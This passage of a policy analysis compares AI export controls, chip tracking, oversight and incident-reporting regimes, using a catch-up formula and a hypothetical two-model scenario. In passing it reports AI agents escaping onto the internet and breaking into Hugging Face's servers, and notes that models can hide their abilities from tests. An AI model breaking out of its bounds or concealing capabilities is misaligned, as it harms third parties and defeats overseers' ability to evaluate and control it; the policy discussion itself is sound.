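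Other entries depend on a model's training data or its use. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive Chinese information, and would usually require a licence for those trained on "important data". It would also ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI that helps to find software flaws. The commerce ministry says the rules are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura sees the choice of AI, solar power and biotechnology, industries where China has a growing edge, as a signal to the West (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). Both motives could easily be true, since the ban on malicious code is hard to explain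 as industrial policy and safety is an unlikely reason to control solar panels.

The controls have wide exemptions: they exclude technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model through an app or programming interface. Beijing thus treats transferring a model as an export and providing its answers as a service, while Washington's June letter to Anthropic restricted both.

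The only new duty now in force, since 16 October, is that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad before they settle the final list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and released their models within a week, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. In their present form, the Chinese controls will do little to slow the spread of open-weight models.

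### How long a chip shortage delays a rival

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long denying chips can delay a developer. Suppose a leading developer has just trained a model with a certain ability, a restricted developer has 1/k of the leader's compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for that ability by a factor of g each year. The restricted developer can match the model once methods have improved by a factor of k, which takes ln k / ln g years. With a tenth of the compute (k = 10) and a threefold improvement each year (g = 3), the delay is about 2.1 years.

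The formula makes four assumptions, none of which is quite true: both developers learn of better methods at the same time, ability depends only on compute and methods, the restricted developer's compute stays constant, and that developer cannot copy the leader's model.

The delay also depends heavily on the choice of g, for which *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table gives the delay in months for both ends of that range and one value between them. The first row compares the largest Chinese training runs with a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the last compares them with xAI's Grok-3.

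| Leader's advantage in compute | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 23 times | 34 months | 16 months | 9 months |

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster in 2026, so progress is probably no longer at the slow end of the range. However, the company credits larger computers as well as better research.

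The restricted developer's compute will not stay constant either. If it grows h-fold a year, the delay becomes ln k / ln(g × h). Frontier training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to the UN board. If a developer kept up this growth but always had a tenth of the leader's compute, it would be 11 months behind when g = 3, compared with 25 months if its compute stayed constant. Cutting its share to 1/23 would add only about four months to the 11. Stopping the growth therefore delays the developer much more than somewhat widening the compute gap, so smuggled, rented and domestically made chips matter a great deal because they let its compute keep growing.

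### What has happened to the gap

AISI found that Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than in 2025. This is the best available measurement of the gap.

A gap of four to seven months is much shorter than the formula predicts with g = 3. If China's best developers had a tenth of the compute and it never grew, a seven-month gap would mean that methods improve 52-fold a year, and a four-month gap would mean 1,000-fold. The first figure is at the edge of the published estimates and the second is far beyond them. More likely, Chinese developers have more than a tenth of the compute, their compute is growing, or they learn directly from American models.

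This does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them. ChinaTalk still considers China short of compute compared with the United States. But the gap narrowed while the controls were in force, so they have not produced the multi-year lead that a slow g would suggest. AISI's comparison covers only cyber tasks and released models, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

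#### Smuggling and home-made chips

Smugglers buy chips for a supposed use in one country and then send them to China. According to a US indictment, people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies so that the real ones could leave unnoticed. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, of sending technology on to China. The Commerce and Justice departments say they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in summer 2025. The total number of smuggled chips is hard to judge from trade figures, because chips imported into Malaysia could supply smugglers, lawful rentals or local companies.

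China is also making more of its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The former congressman who wrote the article argues that export controls caused this growth. He compares the chip controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites free of American parts.

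He is probably right that the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to switch suppliers, but selling them more American chips would not necessarily reverse the trend. Beijing restricted H200 imports after Washington had allowed them, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and James reports that domestic suppliers had already taken the market by the time the first H200s arrived. His figures also count chips without measuring their performance. Washington has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Match Act would extend controls to the machines that make chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

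#### Copying a model through its answers

Chip controls do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs an account with access to the stronger model and far less compute than that model's original training run used. The formula's assumption that a restricted developer must repeat the leader's work therefore does not hold. Distillation helps developers catch up much more than it helps them take the lead.

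Only the company that runs the stronger model can make this harder, by checking its customers and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. The November rule on rented chips does not help, because the Chinese company is buying answers and very little computing power.

### Tracking chips as a form of monitoring

A government that keeps count of chips can also learn who is able to train a large model. The UN board describes a system in which a developer notifies an authority before a big training run, and the data centre checks the notice before it provides the computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further, proposing that countries be allowed to import the best chips only if they accept inspections of their AI industry. It suggests starting with a registry of chips, each with a unique identity, followed by random audits and security features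 built into the chips.

American law is moving towards a registry of exported chips. Suppliers who use the exemption for American companies in the five newly controlled countries must report their sales every month. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether an exported chip is still where it should be. The options include inspections, statements from the buyer and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

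Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Foster has an interest in the bill, and the association represents companies that would bear the cost.

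The bill may be weak because of the choice it leaves to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a March version accepted periodic inspections as sufficient and gave the department up to a year to impose any requirement. An operator who knows when inspectors will come can move chips back for the day. Nuclear inspectors give short notice for this reason, and Congress could easily write the same condition into the law.

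A location check also cannot show who is using the chip. A server in Malaysia that passes every check could be training a model for a company in Shanghai, so the government still needs the customer records that the November rule requires. Proving what a chip is computing is much harder than checking its location. Expert estimates of what this would take, collected by the UN board, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, at least between states that do not trust each other.

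### Does delay make anyone safer?

Chip controls mainly affect one route to harm, a rival state building its own model. They do not prevent misuse by an American company's customers, accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or open-weight release. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a shortage would only limit how many copies a thief could run at once.

Supporters reply that even a temporary delay is valuable, because it gives defenders time to repair networks, researchers time to improve safeguards and governments time to write rules. AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber test, so a lead of four to seven months is roughly long enough to build one more. British companies also have some months to act on the NCSC's advice before open-weight models are likely to match Astra's hacking ability. These benefits are real but much smaller than those of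 a two-year delay.

The delay that export controls create helps only if somebody uses the time, and the controls do not require American developers to use any of their lead for safety work. A large lead could make it easier for the US government to slow its own companies down, since they would be in less danger of being overtaken. There is little sign of this so far. After more than three years of chip controls, Trump still pulled the first draft of his testing order, reportedly because of fears about Chinese competition.

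## How the oversight rules and export controls compare

Export controls can give developers more time, but the other instruments largely determine how developers use it. The table compares the eight cases. A "mistake" here is a wrong decision, such as clearing a dangerous model or blocking a harmless one. The last column uses the four routes to harm: misuse by customers, a rival copying or catching up, accidents inside the developer, and open-weight release.

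| Case | Who holds the information | Who decides | Legal force | Speed | Can a mistake be undone? | What the public learns | Routes to harm it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer; the state gets summaries | The developer sets the standard; the attorney general can sue | Binding, up to $1 million per violation | Report on release day, incidents within 15 days | Yes, by amending the report or framework | Framework and release report, with redactions | Misuse, theft and accidents, mostly through disclosure |
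| EU AI Act | The developer; the AI Office can demand it | The Commission, subject to the EU's court | Binding, up to 3% of turnover | Weeks for documents, longer for a test | Mostly, but a recall cannot retrieve open weights | Training summaries; no findings so far | All four, but open weights mainly before release |
| Government testing | The developer and the institute | The developer | None | Days to test, weeks to publish | Yes, by testing again | AISI's scores, little from its American counterpart | Mainly misuse; open-weight models after release |
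| Executive Order 14409 | The developer and security agencies | The NSA director sets the threshold; the developer chooses to take part | None by itself | Up to 30 days | Yes, but with no appeal | Almost nothing | Misuse, mainly hacking |
| Agent break-outs of 2026 | The developer, sometimes the victim | The developer | Very little; the October guidance is voluntary | A week to several months before disclosure | The developer can correct its account but not the break-in | Mostly the developer's own account | Accidents |
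| Independent audits | The developer and its auditor | Mostly the developer | Binding in Illinois from 2028, otherwise voluntary | About 11 weeks for METR's longest review | Yes, at the next audit | A redacted report in Illinois, nothing required under the accord | Misuse, theft and accidents |
| June order on Anthropic | The government, which published no evidence | The Commerce secretary | Binding, with criminal penalties | Under five hours | Yes, after 18 days | A letter that reporters obtained | Misuse, briefly |
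| Chip and weight controls | Sellers, data centres and BIS | The Commerce Department | Binding | Months or years to take effect | A refusal, yes; an exported chip, rarely | The rules, little about single licences | A rival's own training runs |

In most of these cases the developer has the facts and chooses how to describe them. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission now accepts complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, as well as confidential tips from people who work with AI developers. Chip controls depend less on developers, because each chip has a seller and a physical location.

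American policy has been strictest where a mistake is easiest to undo. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in an evening and could switch it back on as easily. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review under Executive Order 14409 and were exempt from the Biden administration's rule on weights.

The column on legal force also understates how much pressure a voluntary scheme can put on companies. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, describes export authority as the binding power to use when cooperation is no longer enough. During the GPT-5.6 preview, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", yet OpenAI waited 13 days. China, by contrast, has had published rules for releasing chatbots since 2023. A service able to influence public opinion must pass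 a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the Chinese public. The rules include political censorship that American companies would refuse, but companies can at least plan for them.

### Two models under every regime

In a hypothetical example, an American firm with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it worldwide. A Chinese firm trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 operations, about two and a half times the largest Chinese runs so far. Both firms decide on the size of their runs and start training on 2 November 2026, train for 90 days at a steady rate, and release their models on 1 March 2027.

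The closed model passes the European threshold of 10^25 on day 3 and the American states' threshold of 10^26 on day 30. The open-weight model passes the European threshold on day 18 and never reaches the American one.

Some duties begin before either model passes a threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute test or learning that it will. Both firms know on 2 November that they will meet it, so both notices are due by 16 November, 15 weeks before release. Under California's statute, in AGORA's copy, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run for which it "intends to use" enough compute, so the American firm needs a published framework from the start of the run.

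The table shows each firm's obligations, assuming that both supply models in Europe, that the American firm has signed the EU's Code of Practice but the Chinese firm has not, and that neither has signed the White House accord.

| Regime | Closed American model | Open-weight Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| California | To the public: framework from 2 November, release report by 1 March. To the Office of Emergency Services: a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, incidents within 15 days | Nothing |
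| New York, from 1 January 2027 | To the Department of Financial Services: an ownership statement before any development, sale or use in the state, renewed every two years; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours. To the public: framework, and release report by 1 March | Nothing |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | To the state's emergency agency: a yearly ownership statement, internal-use summaries every three months, incidents within 72 hours. To the public: release report by 1 March; from 2028, a framework and a redacted audit report | Nothing |
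| EU AI Act | To the Commission: notice by 16 November, full framework by 21 December, incidents within days. To the public: training summary by 1 March | To the Commission: notice by 16 November, incidents "without undue delay". To the public: training summary by 1 March. Tests and risk reduction throughout |
| AISI and its American counterpart | Nothing, unless it signs an agreement | Nothing, but they can test the model without permission from 1 March |
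| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it can offer up to 30 days' access | Nothing; the review reportedly excludes open weights |
| White House accord and October guidance | Nothing; it can report incidents voluntarily | Nothing |
| US export controls | Nothing, unless the Commerce Department sends a letter | Nothing on the model; its suppliers need licences for advanced chips |
| Chinese rules | Assessment and filing, if it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public | The same for a public chatbot; advance registration if the model counts as a listed technology |

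The AI Office can read the American firm's full framework ten weeks before release, while Californian officials may not see the report on the model itself until release day. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is $60 million for a firm this size, or 60 times California's maximum for one violation. In Illinois, a firm that ignored the ownership filing for a whole year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees, under 0.02% of its revenue.

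New York's incident-reporting deadline is tighter than Governor Hochul's signing memo suggested. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On the natural reading, a company gains little by investigating slowly. Illinois uses the same test.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and audit requirements begin in 2028, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to give release reports the same start date. The act also lets the developer redact the audit report before the attorney general receives it, so the state may know no more than the public.

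If the closed model's agents broke into another company's servers after release, without hurting anyone or causing enormous damage, the three states would probably require no report. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. For companies that have not signed the Code, the Act's deadline is "without undue delay" (Springlex, 2024).

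Releasing its model as open source would not exempt the Chinese firm from the EU's rules, because the open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. The firm can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider also needs an authorised representative in the Union before it puts a model on the market, which would give the AI Office a contact there.

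So, apart from its own government's rules, the model that nobody can withdraw faces binding duties only in Europe. Its smaller training run is a weak reason to exempt it elsewhere. The American firm used six times as much compute, but by the catch-up formula, better methods close a sixfold gap in 20 months if they improve threefold a year, and in nine months if they improve tenfold. A Chinese model trained on the same 5 × 10^25 operations in late 2027 could therefore match the closed model and still fall outside all three state laws.

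### Reaching people who will not cooperate

Export controls are the only instrument in this comparison that affects a party that refuses all contact, because they put the duty on its suppliers. California cannot audit a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a Chinese military buyer will not answer an information request. But Nvidia and the owner of a Malaysian data centre have to check the buyer, and both have something to lose if they don't.

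Oversight rules cover risks that export controls leave out because no foreign customer is involved. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a licensing officer would have had no transaction to examine. The same is true when an American criminal uses an ordinary account.

Oversight rules can also influence foreign companies, because a firm that wants European customers has a reason to cooperate with European regulators. Arab48 reports that the Commission's August requests also went to Chinese companies. Export controls, in turn, can affect people at home, as the June order did when it cut off Americans along with everyone else.

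This reply is convincing for a company that sells subscriptions in Europe. It is much weaker for the Chinese firm in the example if the firm earns nothing there, because the Commission would struggle to collect a fine and could not recall the copies. It fails for an intelligence service. Within the United States, the June export control order cut off American customers but not Anthropic's American staff, so it could not have prevented an accident during testing.

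The two kinds of control therefore cannot replace each other, though some oversight rules can formally replace others. California, New York and Illinois all let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the state has approved it as equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In California and New York, a federal "guidance document" can qualify, so either state might approve the October guidance. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then break state law if it didn't meet it. Few developers would choose this, because the guidance covers many more incidents than the statutes do.

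### A decision to block a model needs a test

An official can apply a chip export rule by checking the manufacturer's specifications, but no such specification exists for a model's danger. Before blocking a model, the government needs to know how much more it would let an attacker do than the same attacker could already do with other models, because only that difference justifies an order.

In June the government had Amazon's report on the first question and has shown no evidence that it had examined the second. Anthropic later ran the comparison and found that even one of its small models could do the same things. Such a test need not take long, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. A one-week order could have covered a comparison like this, but the actual order lasted 18 days. AISI was that quick only because it had already spent five months building the simulated network. A government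 that wants to make good emergency decisions about models therefore has to pay for a testing institute before the emergency.

Under EU law, the Commission must have a model tested before it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, so it can use this power only when testers are available. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff.

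Testing also depends on the power to deny access. If an institute finds a serious danger and the developer disagrees, somebody else has to be able to stop the release.

A defender of the June order could answer that denial is most valuable when there is no time to test or the test cannot be trusted. Models can hide what they can do, and a government that always waits for proof will sometimes act too late. Chip controls also show that large-scale export restrictions can operate without evaluating any model.

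The argument about time is right for the first few days, so it supports a provisional order like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which expires unless the government produces evidence, rather than an open-ended order. Distrust of tests is a reason to test more thoroughly, with safeguards off and more time, because without any test officials have only the accounts of the company and its competitors. Chip controls are a fair counterexample for individual licences, but the best evidence on whether the policy works, the gap of four to seven months between Chinese and closed models, comes from AISI's evaluations.

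### Release day, the company or the calendar

In the example, most of the American firm's public duties fall due on 1 March. Release is a convenient trigger for these duties because everybody can see it. Hogue-Spears argues that frontier regulation now "lives at the release gate", where governments decide who receives a finished model. Release is the natural point to act against customer misuse and the last chance to act on open weights.

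The main complaint about release deadlines is that they produce rushed safety work. Before a launch, a company is already doing complicated work to meet a date that its competitors have partly set. If the law also requires a safety report by then, staff will finish it on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers will drop more useful work to do it. The deadline also implies that a model is harmless until release, though employees may have used it for months and a thief could already have copied it.

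Fixed reporting dates would avoid both problems. Developers would report every quarter on all their models, including those they never release. A report on the second quarter of 2026 would have covered OpenAI's agents getting onto the internet on 26 May and the alert of 27 June. If it had been due on 1 July, OpenAI would have had to explain both events ten days before the break-in at Hugging Face. In practice a company would want a few weeks to write the report, so it might have arrived after the break-in.

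California already has a quarterly duty of this kind, but it is weak. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does few assessments has little to report. Developers can also change the schedule just by telling the state, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree.

A quarterly report can arrive long after the danger. GPT-5.6 went on sale on 9 July, so if reports were due on the first day of each quarter, the public would have waited 12 weeks for the next one. Until then, people would have to use the last model's results as evidence about the new one, which is reasonable if progress is steady and safeguards have a safety margin. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling in under five months. At a doubling time of five months, a model finished three months after the last report could handle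 tasks about 1.5 times as long, and one finished after six months about 2.3 times. Safeguards would need to be strong enough for that future model, and if AI speeds up research much further, quarterly reports will be too slow.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers as companies, not particular models. They suggest a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They point out that banks are regulated partly in this way because a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug does not change after it leaves the factory.

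Part of the case for company-wide rules is that training compute has no clean definition. It is unclear whether the count should include compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a crash. If a run of 9 × 10^25 operations fails and has to repeat 15% of its work, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 when the repeated work counts, which is over the American threshold. If the repeated work doesn't count, the run stays under it. A definition based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them. Company-wide rules can also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as a spy on the staff or a stolen training method.

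A company trigger would fix a weakness in the state laws by making the size of each model irrelevant. The laws already pick out large developers by revenue, but their frameworks and release reports apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold most of Anthropic's 2026 models may not exceed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same figure of $1 billion in AI spending, together with a small revenue test. The American firm in the example would need to spend half its revenue on AI development to qualify, which is plausible for a company training at that scale but not certain.

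Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the limit. They answer that the leading firms would still need special rules, because the newest risks appear there first. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

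That gap matters most for open weights. Good company procedures reduce theft and accidents, but once a developer has published the weights, its procedures no longer protect anyone, and the danger depends on the model. The EU's model-based rule works better here than a spending rule because it covers the Chinese firm whatever its budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure proposal would require a covered developer to report at regular intervals and to disclose any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or a serious risk, whether or not the company calls it a release. Publishing a strong model's weights would clearly count. The notice would be useful only if it came before the upload.
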